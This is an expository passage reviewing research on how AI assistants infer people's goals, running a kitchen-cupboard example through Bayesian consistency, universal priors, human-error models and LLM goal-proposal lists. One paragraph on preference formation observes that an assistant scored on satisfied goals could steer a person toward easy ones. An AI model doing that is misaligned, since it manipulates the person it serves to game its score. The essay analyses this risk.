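Some such requirement is needed, because a prior can have weight all around the truth and still lead a learner away from it. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that when each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, such as a cupboard door being open or shut, any prior that does not exclude the truth will lead the learner to it with enough data. Freedman had shown in 1963 that this can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. In his example, a learner observes whole numbers and tries to work out how often each one comes up. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet the learner becomes certain of a different distribution. A neighbourhood in Freedman's sense constrains only finitely many of the numbers, so two distributions can be neighbours and still differ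 widely on the rest.

Freedman designed that prior to give bad results, and Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians usually object that nobody would ever use such a prior. The two then answer with priors that practising Bayesians had recommended. In one problem, a statistician estimates a quantity from noisy measurements without knowing the shape of the noise. For some kinds of noise, the Bayesian estimate ends up near one of two wrong values, one too high and the other too low by the same amount, about equally often. A plain average of the measurements would have converged on the right answer.

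In the kitchen example, the problem would arise if the resident's preference were tacit and no sentence stated it exactly. Even if the prior gave weight to sentences that came close, that wouldn't guarantee that learning ends up close to what she wants. Nobody has checked a language model's implicit prior for such failures, and it isn't obvious how to do so. Diaconis and Freedman offer some reassurance by describing a class of priors that are consistent for every truth and can approximate any prior a person starts with.

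*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that if the prior excludes the truth, the posterior gathers near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) had shown that there may be several such hypotheses and that the posterior need not settle on one of them. Suppose the assistant considers only the two goals above, with their rates of 80 and 20 per cent, but the resident leaves the door open only when rain is forecast, which is half of all nights. Both goals fit equally badly, so each night moves the log odds two bits in one direction or the other at random. The assistant will become almost certain of one goal, then almost certain of the other, and will keep switching indefinitely. If rain is forecast on 55 per cent of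 nights instead, it will become permanently almost certain that she wants the door open, which is wrong whenever the forecast is dry.

All these results concern the long run, and none limits how long learning can take. The speed of learning depends on how much prior probability lies near the truth. To show how fast the posterior converges, Kleijn and van der Vaart need a condition on prior mass as well as one on the size of the hypothesis space. A prior above zero may be enough for a learner with unlimited time, but it may not be enough to learn this month that the resident wants the door left alone.

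### A prior over everything

Ray Solomonoff founded the theory of universal prediction, whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating the data. Including them all means giving complex hypotheses little prior probability. A hypothesis $\mu$ whose shortest program is $K(\mu)$ bits long gets a prior proportional to $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit halves the prior.

Any Bayesian predictor with a countable set of hypotheses makes its forecasts from a mixture $\xi$, the average of all their forecasts weighted by prior. Because every term in this average is at least zero, the mixture gives any data $x$ at least the share that the true hypothesis contributes:

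$$\xi(x) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x)} + \log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

Here $w_\mu$ is the prior of the true hypothesis, and $\log_2(1/\xi(x))$ measures how improbable the data were under the predictor. The predictor's total loss is therefore at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ bits more than that of a predictor that used the true hypothesis from the start. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a related bound, limiting the expected total forecasting error to $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. With Solomonoff's prior, both limits grow in proportion to $K(\mu)$, the length of the shortest description of $\mu$.

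A goal can require a long description even if no part of it is strange. Suppose the way the resident likes her kitchen has six details, each shared by one household in ten, independently of the others. The combination has a prior of one in a million, although no single detail is rare. Most people's homes probably have six such details.

The length of a description depends on the language. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, note that switching from one universal programming language to another changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that the effect on the prior is exponential and may be large. A language model trained on human writing has in effect a language in which "put the breakfast things away" is short, whereas a program that defined breakfast from scratch would be very long. The model's prior should therefore suit ordinary human goals far better than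 Solomonoff's. It helps less with goals that people rarely write about, and measured accuracy on unusual preferences is a better guide than theory to the size of that gap.

An assistant has to act as well as predict, which creates a further problem. *Embedded Agency* points out that a predictor's loss is bounded even when the truth is outside its hypothesis space, because it does nearly as well as its best hypothesis. But its estimates of hidden quantities may still be bad, and known guarantees about the quality of its actions assume realizability, meaning that the truth is in the hypothesis space. An assistant could predict the state of the cupboard door perfectly and still be wrong about the goal behind it.

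### The person can simply say it

The best reply to the objection is that the evidence needed for a goal grows only with the logarithm of its improbability. Making a goal a thousand times less probable adds only ten bits, or about eight nights of the clear habit. Each night can also provide evidence about several details at once. If the assistant tracks the six details of the kitchen separately, and each has a habit as clear as the door's, then each detail starts at 9 to 1 against and reaches even odds in about three nights. The whole combination starts at one in a million but takes hardly longer than any one detail.

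The assistant can also learn from what people tell it, as well as from watching them. In an essay on how often people meet strong evidence, Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. Before he speaks, the odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at best one to a million. Afterwards, the listener would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows that name. Hearing the name has shifted the listener's odds by a factor of 20 million, or roughly 24 bits.

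The resident can do the same. Suppose that on a given evening she has one chance in twenty of saying "please leave the left-hand cupboard open" if she wants that, and one chance in a hundred million of saying it by a slip or as an obscure joke if she doesn't. The sentence then provides about 22 bits of evidence for that goal. If the goal started with a probability of one in a million, 900,000 to 1 behind the usual goal, it is now ahead by more than 5 to 1, so her request saves the assistant more than two weeks of watching.

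Language models seem well suited to this. Ma and colleagues' system could add her goal to its list as soon as she stated it. Most of the information in her sentence distinguishes this goal from everything else she might have wanted, and a model that understands the sentence gets that information at once. If people state their unusual goals, the prior probability of those goals hardly matters.

Statements are not always this informative, though. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a response to Xu, accepts the point about names but limits it to questions where sources are mostly honest and the prior is tiny. A man's statement that he isn't gay is only weak evidence, because many people would say so either way. Answers about household preferences can be weak evidence too. Suppose the assistant asks the resident whether she minds the cupboard being shut. Out of politeness, she might say "no, it's fine"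 60 per cent of the time if she does mind, against 95 per cent if she doesn't. Her answer is then two-thirds of a bit of evidence for the wrong goal, which cancels the evidence from about half a night of watching.

### What people leave unsaid

A sentence provides 22 bits only if somebody says it. The resident may not think of the cupboard door until she finds it shut, and then she opens it and gets on with breakfast without mentioning it. She can't state preferences that are tacit or that she hasn't formed yet. The goals that people readily mention may also be the ones that others have often written down. If so, the reply works best where the prior already gave the goal enough probability.

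The assistant could ask the resident about her goal, but what it asks depends on its prior. If it asks yes-or-no questions in the most efficient order, it identifies a goal with prior probability $p$ after about $\log_2(1/p)$ questions. A resident with the usual goal answers one or two, and a resident with a one-in-a-million goal answers about twenty. Since every question takes some of her attention, a considerate assistant would give up long before the twentieth, and so it probably wouldn't learn the goals of the people its prior serves worst.

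Asking the resident an open question partly avoids this difficulty. Suppose there are 100,000 possible household quirks, each found in one person in 10,000. No single quirk is worth asking about, but the average person has ten. An assistant that knew this would be almost certain that the resident wants something unusual, and could ask whether it should do anything differently. The assistant would need an accurate estimate of the total probability of all the goals it can't guess, and the resident would need to remember the cupboard when asked.

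Theorists have built extreme cases in which AIXI, an idealised agent that plans using a prior over all computable environments, can never find out that its prior is wrong. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior", which gives every environment some weight but gives a great deal of it to one where any departure from a chosen routine leads to zero reward for ever. As long as the agent keeps to the routine, this environment looks exactly like the others, so its probability never changes. If the routine earns a reasonable reward, the agent has no reason to risk departing from it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that maximising expected reward does not make an agent explore enough, whatever positive prior it has, so the prior's bias can last indefinitely.

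This doesn't contradict the logarithmic bound, because the bound limits how badly an agent predicts what it observes, and the agent never observes what would have happened if it had left the routine. A kitchen assistant with a dogmatic prior would be convinced that questions about cupboards ruin relationships, and would never ask one. No sensible designer would choose such a prior, but the resident could produce a similar result by giving up. If she stops reopening a door that the assistant always shuts again, the assistant sees a resident who appears content, and it learns nothing from further nights. In an assistance game she has a reason to keep teaching, but busy people may not bother. Language model agents also have a more ordinary version of this fault. Ma and colleagues cite research in which such agents, early in a conversation, made confident assumptions about what the user wanted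 and then failed to recover from them.

### Whether a learned model pays only the logarithm

Everything so far has assumed that the assistant applies Bayes' rule exactly, and a trained language model only approximates it. Li and Teng ask how much of the guarantee survives. Write $\eta$ for the model's shortfall, the number of bits by which its predictions are worse than the exact mixture's, averaged over everything the prior says it might face. In a hypothetical environment with prior $w$, the exact predictor's total error is of order $\log(1/w)$. For the approximate one, the bound becomes

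$$O\!\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

With a prior of one in a million, the logarithm is about 20. If the model falls short by only a thousandth of a bit on average, $\eta/w$ is 1,000. The penalty for a small prior can then grow in proportion to its rarity rather than to the logarithm, which makes the reply much weaker.

Li and Teng prove that no better bound is possible in the worst case by constructing a bad predictor that scores well. They choose an opening stretch of data that always occurs in one rare environment but has a probability of, say, one in a million under the mixture. They then replace the next thousand predictions after this opening with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss when the opening occurs, so a thousand of them add at most a thousandth of a bit on average, which would hardly show in an overall test. But in the rare environment,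 all thousand predictions are coin flips. For the resident, this would mean a model that predicts very well across households in general but, once it has seen what is odd about hers, does no better than chance for almost three years.

The result shows that such failures can occur despite a low average error, but not that they occur in real models. Averaged over environments in proportion to their priors, the extra error is less than $\eta$, so most people would notice nothing. The paper is also only days old, and Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs before checking and revising them, though the coin-flip construction is simple enough to verify by hand. They also show that the bound for a group of environments depends on the group's share of the training data. If developers devoted 1 per cent of the training data to people with some kind of unusual goal, the two terms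 in the example above would be about 7 and 0.1. Increasing a group's share is a practical remedy for rare goals that somebody has identified, but it is much less practical for a preference unique to one household.

### The facts in dispute

Both sides accept Bayes' rule and disagree mostly about quantities that researchers could measure, such as how small a prior language models give to the goals people turn out to have. The assistant needs little more than a week of the clear habit if that prior is one in a thousand, but nearly a month if it is one in a billion, and by then the resident may have stopped correcting the assistant.

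The amount of evidence in ordinary behaviour matters still more, and it varies between goals. Somebody reopening a cupboard door every morning is close to the best case. A preference that shows only as a slight tendency, or only when guests come, may provide so little evidence that no realistic prior would be large enough to make up for it.

The objection's practical importance also depends on how often people volunteer their unusual wishes, and how many they mention when an assistant asks an open question. If people mention nearly all of them, the defenders of language models are right in practice, however little probability the priors give those wishes. To find out, researchers would need to study real people instead of simulated users, and have some way of learning later what those people forgot to say.

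It remains unknown whether a trained model updates as far as Bayes' rule requires when the evidence points to a goal it had assigned very low probability. If it does, the evidence it needs will grow roughly with the logarithm of the inverse of that probability. If it instead keeps reverting to what most people want, the resident could state her wish plainly and still find the door shut the following week.

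## The view that the set of goals was not the main difficulty

Even if the assistant can consider every possible reward function and assigns a substantial prior probability to the resident's own goal, it still has to work out what it can learn about her from an open cupboard door. That depends on its model of human behavior. Researchers who take the third position think getting this model right was always the harder part of the problem.

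The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for this view by assuming away limits on data and computing power. In his "easy goal inference problem", a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open even though the machine already has all the behavioural evidence there could ever be.

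The table lets a machine copy the person exactly, including her mistakes. To serve her better than she serves herself, the machine must know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. Better prediction doesn't help, since a perfect predictor forecasts her mistakes along with everything else. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He grants that simple error models do well enough in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

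### Wrong conclusions about ordinary goals

A learner can misread even ordinary goals. In an essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. In another example, a man keeps forgetting his passwords, and a learner with no concept of forgetting may infer that he intends to keep resetting them.

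Their most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper. The work takes 1 unit of effort whenever she does it, and the learner has to infer how much she values having it done. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, because she gains nothing by waiting. Alice cares about the paper but puts it off until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans ran a learner that assumed noisy rationality, and after six days of waiting it was very confident that the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally wrote it, the learner treated the whole sequence as noise and returned to roughly its starting estimate. A second learner, which allowed for people who give too much weight to immediate effort, never became confident that she didn't care.

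A higher prior probability on Alice's real goal would only have delayed the first learner's mistake, because the learner counted every day of waiting as further evidence against that goal. The previous section's objection assumes that evidence can make up for a small prior, but when the learner's model of the human is wrong, evidence can lower the real goal's probability even further.

When a person is following a long plan, a system can predict her actions well and still be wrong about her goals. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her correctly 99 per cent of the time. One that models her plan could be right every time, but a few small errors about the details would bring it below 99 per cent, and a designer choosing by accuracy would then pick the wrong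 system. Incomplete records make this problem worse. For example, a website may have logged every evening a student spent reading course notes but have no record of the exam she was studying for.

A present-day language model would probably interpret the café story correctly, because its training data contains many similar stories. These examples are therefore strongest as evidence against older learners that use a fixed formula for human behaviour.

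### Two explanations for one open door

The resident leaves her cupboard open on 80 per cent of nights. Here are two accounts of her, each pairing a goal with a way of acting on it.

| Her goal | How she acts | Nights open | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door open | Does what she wants on 80% of nights and shuts it absent-mindedly on the rest | 80% | Leave it open |
| The door shut | Forgets about it on 80% of nights | 80% | Shut it for her |

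If each night is independent of the others, the two accounts give the same probability to any sequence of nights, so watching provides no evidence for one over the other. An assistant that starts at 3 to 1 in favour of the first account will still be at 3 to 1 after ten years of watching, and the two accounts call for opposite kinds of help.

Each new observation rules out some pairs of goal and bias, but another pair can always account for it. Suppose a friend reminds her about the door and she shuts it. She might have wanted it shut and forgotten, or she might have wanted it open but give in easily to other people.

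Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their term "planner" covers whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all her rationality and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway.

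Such a planner looks contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, the usual scientific response to contrived ones, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward together. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.

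A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of these people's preferences would need to specify both effects. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible account.

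They do prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. The noisily rational model shows why. Write $r$ for how much more reward the resident gets from an open door than from a shut one. Then

$$P(\text{open}) = \frac{e^{\beta r}}{e^{\beta r} + 1}$$

and only the product $\beta r$ affects what she does. A product of about 1.39 gives 80 per cent. She may want the door open ($r = 1$) and tend to do what she wants ($\beta = 1.39$), or want it shut ($r = -1$) and tend to do the opposite ($\beta = -1.39$). The second description is hardly longer than the first. Designers exclude it by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, which is reasonable, but no observation of her behaviour justified that choice. Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices normative assumptions and argue that any learner needs some.

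A hypothesis space that contains every goal also contains the opposite of every goal, so the breadth that language models provide doesn't help with this problem. But the theorem applies to a learner that relies only on observed behaviour and a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Human writing is full of such judgements, and a model trained on it could learn many of them.

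The resident can also say "I keep forgetting to shut that door". The assistant can then choose between the two accounts in the table, provided it assumes that people are mostly right about their own lapses. This assumption seems safe for cupboards but is less safe for larger matters, because people have blind spots about their own biases, and their reports of their values can change with the order of the questions.

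### How much a slightly wrong human model costs

No human model will ever be exactly right, so it matters how quickly small errors in the model lead to large errors about the goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports a discouraging result for the worst case and a more hopeful one under an added condition.

In the worst case, a human model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real behaviour, in every situation and for every goal she might have, and still lead the learner to a reward very far from hers. The result covers settings where people choose from a continuous range of actions. In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her goal $\theta$ also lies between 0 and 1. She has one quirk, which is that if her $\theta$ is below 0.001, her chance of picking a number in a tiny window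 is multiplied by about a billion. The window can be so narrow that she still almost never picks a number inside it, so a model without the quirk describes her nearly perfectly on average. But if the learner sees only one choice and it falls in that window, the correct model would point to a $\theta$ below 0.001, while the model without the quirk may point to one near 1.

Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because they had to place the quirk exactly where the data fell. Their hopeful result excludes them by requiring strong log-concavity. Roughly, the log-probability of each action, viewed as a function of $\theta$, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. In their informal version, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. Under this condition,

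$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde{\pi})\right]$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true goal, $\tilde{\theta}$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's real behaviour and $\tilde{\pi}$ the human model. The right-hand side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over the situations she actually encounters. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the squared error in the goal.

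They tested this with simulated people on small grid maps and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The simulated people underestimated the role of chance, overvalued the near future or were still learning the game. In each case, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Ten real people also played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad that lay off to one side. The learner's error about the goal shrank as the researchers shifted its human model from near-perfect play towards the imitation. However, the learner had to find only one number, the pad's horizontal position. In a whole kitchen, it could mistake a bias for a preference in many more ways.

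An earlier study, *Human irrationality* (2021), found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes she can see both infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one. Learners that modelled her bias correctly sometimes inferred more from her behaviour than they would have from a rational person's.

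Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard human models tolerate when data are unlimited. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates none. If the learned reward only has to imply the same best behaviour as the true one, the noisily rational model works for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. If the learned reward must also correctly rank all the worse ways of behaving, the model tolerates only a wrong value of $\beta$.

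Alice fails even the easier of these two tests because on most days her most likely action is to wait, which is not the best one. Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong assumption about how much a person discounts the future or what her actions lead to. But their analysis requires an exact match, and they expect that a nearly correct assumption would give a nearly correct reward.

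A year later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced the exact match with a measure of distance. They conclude that very mild errors in the human model can produce very large errors in the reward. They also criticise the distance that Hong and colleagues used, because a reward function and its negative rank all behaviour in opposite orders, yet the distance between them is tiny when their values are close enough to zero. They add that Hong and colleagues never establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

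The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The hopeful experiments had one unknown quantity in a simple task, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including many that no person has. They note in their 2023 paper that some failures may disappear if the learner considers only likely rewards and the true one is among them. If so, a language model's prior could make up for part of the error in its model of people by favouring goals that people tend to have. But this benefit would come from excluding goals, whereas the optimistic case was that language models allow more goals to be considered. Residents with ordinary goals would gain the most, and the learner would be more likely to mistake a strange goal for a lapse.

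### Whether language models learn how people err

Defenders of language models can reply that the model of human behavior no longer has to be a formula with one parameter. Novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks describe procrastination, forgetfulness and wishful thinking in detail. A language model that has learned from such writing what people want may also have learned how they go wrong.

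Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested this in the spring of 2024 with five models, including GPT-4o. They used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as a guaranteed $5 and a 50% chance of $10. The rational rule is to take the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payoff. People's choices correlated 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with people's choices. Its predictions came closer to the human data when it was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead.

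An assistant with this human model would misread people in predictable ways. For example, if the resident pays too much to insure a cheap toaster, the assistant would infer that she is very attached to it.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, inferring what someone likes from what they choose. The models compared 47 choices among bags of sweets and judged which showed the stronger liking for a particular sweet. For instance, taking one sweet over two others suggests a stronger liking than taking it over nothing. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with that of human observers. This doesn't establish that its inferences were accurate, because human observers also assume that other people are rational, and the experiment had no record of what the choosers really liked. GPT-4o seems to interpret people about as well as a sensible human observer would, and to make the same mistakes.

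Models have improved greatly since 2024, and later results are mixed. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that larger and more advanced models answer questions about preferences more like humans do, but often answer questions about beliefs rationally. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, maximise expected gains by default. These experiments test models' own choices. A model could choose rationally and still predict human mistakes well, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well models predict human behaviour.

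The same caution applies to *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), which gave 12 models choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. Every model chose the better product more often when it was a treat, as people do. According to the psychological theory the paper tested, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made the pattern more human. A model can therefore reproduce people's choices without reproducing the reasons for them, which an assistant needs in order to infer people's goals.

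*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) tested reasons more directly. It used people's stated reasons, such as a doubt that plant-based ingredients would protect well enough, to predict whether they intended to buy a product. The predictions were worse with reasons that a language model had invented for the same people, and the invented reasons often harmed the predictions instead of helping. An assistant should probably ask why the door is open, even if it can think of a dozen plausible explanations.

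Developers can also train a human model on recordings of people whose goals they already know. *AssistanceZero* did this for its building game. It recorded people building houses from assigned designs, trained a network to imitate their moves, and combined the imitation with a search for moves that bring the house closer to the design. Knowing the design made it possible to distinguish a misplaced block from an unusual taste in houses. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by supplying the goal from outside. The method suits a game with assigned designs, but no one has a full specification of what the resident wants, and her mistakes at home may differ from those she makes when following somebody else's design.

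### Whether there is a true reward to find

All the arguments so far depend on the assumption that the resident has a true reward and that the difficulty is finding it. But Christiano suspects that a better science of the mind would show that the question of what people's real goals are "wasn't well defined".

The theory that Sun and colleagues tested gives a concrete reason for this doubt. In it, a shopper values a jar of jam at $\alpha_Q q - \alpha_P p$, where $q$ is its quality, $p$ is its price, and the weights $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_P$ depend on where she is. Suppose the fancy jam is 2 points better than the plain one and costs $3 more. In a farm shop, where jam feels like a luxury, her weights might be 2 for quality and 1 for price. The extra quality then adds 4 to the jar's value and the extra price subtracts 3, so she buys the fancy jar. In a convenience store, both weights might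 be 1, so she buys the plain one. Neither choice is a mistake if the setting is part of what she wants. If the setting biases her instead, one pair of weights may be closer to her true preference, but her behaviour does not show which.

A language model can easily express the second possibility as "fancy jam in farm shops, plain jam in convenience stores", and a reward that includes the setting is realizable again. But this doesn't settle what an assistant should order when she is at home. She may want the fancy jam if the assistant describes it as a treat and the plain jam if it lists the prices first, so the assistant's wording helps create the preference it is trying to discover.

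The same thing happens when people form preferences during a conversation, as they do in Ma and colleagues' version of the assistance game. In an assistance game, the assistant has no reason to mislead the person as long as her reward stays fixed. If her goals can change as they talk and the assistant is scored on the goals it satisfies, it could score well by steering her towards easy ones.

If a person hasn't yet formed a preference, there is no true reward to include in the hypothesis space, as the optimistic view requires, and no goal whose prior probability could be too low, as the objection about small priors claims. How much this matters depends on how many preferences are unformed. A nut allergy doesn't change with the wording of the question, and neither does a wish to keep the cat's bed accessible. Both sides' arguments still apply to stable goals like these, which include many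 of those where a mistake would do serious harm.

People can also know what they want but misunderstand the situation. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The person in charge wants the safe state but is wrong about which switch leads to it. She will accept only a reward that favours the switch she believes is safe, so the robot ends up in the unsafe state. They present a theorem that in such cases no single reward can both satisfy the person, given what she believes, and make the robot do what she expects. They conclude that it makes no sense to speak of one true reward for both the person and the robot.

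The example supports a narrower conclusion than that, because it rewards pressing the switches. A reward for reaching the safe state would suit both the person and the robot, whatever either believed about the switches. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot should work out which outcomes the person expected and aim for them, and a goal stated in words can describe an outcome directly. The theorem therefore weakens the case for language models less than it first appears to.

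It does apply to the many requests that name a means to an end. Suppose the resident asks the assistant to leave the left-hand cupboard open because she thinks the damp shelf is there, when it is actually in the right-hand one. The assistant could interpret her request perfectly, give that interpretation a high probability and follow it every night, and her plates would still be damp.

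## Does the true goal get onto the list that a working system compares?

Bayes' rule compares every goal in the hypothesis space. No working system does this with a language model, because the model can generate too many goals and scoring each one takes time and money. Instead, the model proposes a short list of candidate goals, and the system compares only those. A goal missing from the list has a probability of zero in practice, whatever probability the model would have assigned it. For example, a kitchen assistant might carefully compare ten goals and settle on "keep the worktops clear" when none of the ten mentions the open cupboard door.

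### How long the list has to be

Suppose the model proposes goals by independent sampling, and each proposal has probability $p$ of being the true goal. One proposal misses it with probability $1-p$, and $N$ proposals all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that the true goal is on the list is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

| Probability of the goal per sample | Chance of appearing among 20 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
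|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | about 3 million |

Getting a rare goal with probability $p$ onto the list takes roughly $3/p$ samples, so a goal that is a thousand times rarer needs a thousand times as many. Making the rarer goal probable takes only about eight more nights of evidence from the resident's clear habit, but that evidence doesn't help if the goal isn't on the list.

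Independent sampling also wastes places on the list by repeating goals. If one goal has a probability of 80 per cent, about 16 of 20 samples will be that goal. A model that writes all its candidates in a single reply can avoid this. An idealised model would never repeat a goal and would choose among the remaining ones in proportion to their probabilities. After it listed the dominant goal, each other goal would be five times as likely to come next as under independent sampling. The formula therefore somewhat underestimates the true goal's chance of being listed when a system asks for all the candidates at once.

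Some sampling settings remove unlikely goals altogether. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With top-p sampling, the software keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities reach a threshold in total, and discards the rest. Suppose that after "She wants" the model gives "everything" a probability of 0.7, "the" 0.25 and "one" 0.05. A threshold of 0.9 keeps "everything" and "the". The model will never write "She wants one cupboard door left open", however many samples it produces, though it may still write "She wants the left-hand cupboard open". A goal disappears if the threshold excludes every wording of it.

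Ma and colleagues used a very low threshold, 0.1, for the assistant's questions and the simulated users' replies. They also set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most probable token. These settings make an experiment easier to repeat, but if a system used them to propose goals, a thousand samples would be nearly identical.

### Ranking goals and thinking of them

Ma and colleagues built GOOD, a system that proposes goals and ranks them. To test the ranking separately, they took 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each. In one version, they wrote four rephrasings of every option, so the list had 20 candidates and always included the right answer. In the other, a model saw the question without the options and generated ten candidates. They ran each version three times.

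| Method | Right answer among 20 candidates (%) | Model's own 10 candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| Single pick, GPT-5.4-mini | 58.9 | 32.2 |
| Single pick, GPT-4.1-mini | 63.3 | 34.4 |
| Probabilities stated directly, GPT-5.4-mini | 61.1 | 26.7 |
| Probabilities stated directly, GPT-4.1-mini | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| Answer from the full question, no list | – | 36.7 |
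| Answer from a summary, no list | – | 33.3 |

Pairwise comparison made no mistakes when the right answer was on the list, but was right only a third of the time when the model had to think of the answer itself. The better ranking method also lost its whole advantage. One would expect this if most of the generated lists lacked the right answer, since no ranking method can pick an answer that isn't there. The accuracy figures alone don't show how often it was missing, so bad ranking may have caused some of the errors. Writing a list first didn't help, as the model that answered the full question directly got 11 of the 30 right, compared with 10 for pairwise comparison.

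The questions were about science, not human goals, so the test only suggests where the bottleneck is. Seeing the right answer among the options can help a model recall a fact it would otherwise have missed. A model can't recall a person's goal from its training data, but it can get hints from the person during a conversation, which it could not get from these questions.

### Guessing a word from a few blocks

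In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied the lists of possible goals that observers consider when inferring someone's goal from behaviour. In their game, a player stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word, and the observer tries to guess the word before it is finished. In each of the 16 scenarios, the available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words. A hundred people watched eight scenarios each. The video paused at set points so they could type in as many guesses as they liked and remove those they had given up on.

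The researchers compared these guesses with a model that works from a short list. After every move, the model uses the statistics of English spelling to complete the partial words on the table, and so proposes $N$ new words. It weights each candidate by how common the word is and by how sensible the moves so far would be for someone spelling it. It also corrects for how likely the proposer is to generate that word, then cuts the list to at most $N$. If the player puts I on top of N and K, the model may propose "pink". If she then puts T on top of the P, she has covered a block she would need, and the model drops "pink".

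The researchers also tested exact inference over all the possible words, and a simpler model that proposes words without checking them against earlier moves. On a scale where 1 means identical guesses, the short-list model with $N = 2$ scored 0.35 for similarity to people, exact inference scored 0.31, and the simpler model scored at most 0.32. One half of the participants scored 0.44 against the other half. The differences between models are small, and the researchers tuned the settings to match these same participants. Still, people seem to work from short lists too, and to check their guesses against what the player does.

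On average, shortening the list did not reduce accuracy. The model gave the true word an average probability of 0.177 with two candidates and 0.178 with fifty, compared with 0.153 for exact inference. Exact inference also took about ninety times as long per move as the two-candidate model. But the results varied much more from run to run with two candidates (a standard deviation of 0.218, against 0.049 with fifty), because the model happened to propose the right word early in some runs and missed it in others. The average is useful to a designer choosing between methods, but the resident has only one assistant, and it may be one that misses the right word.

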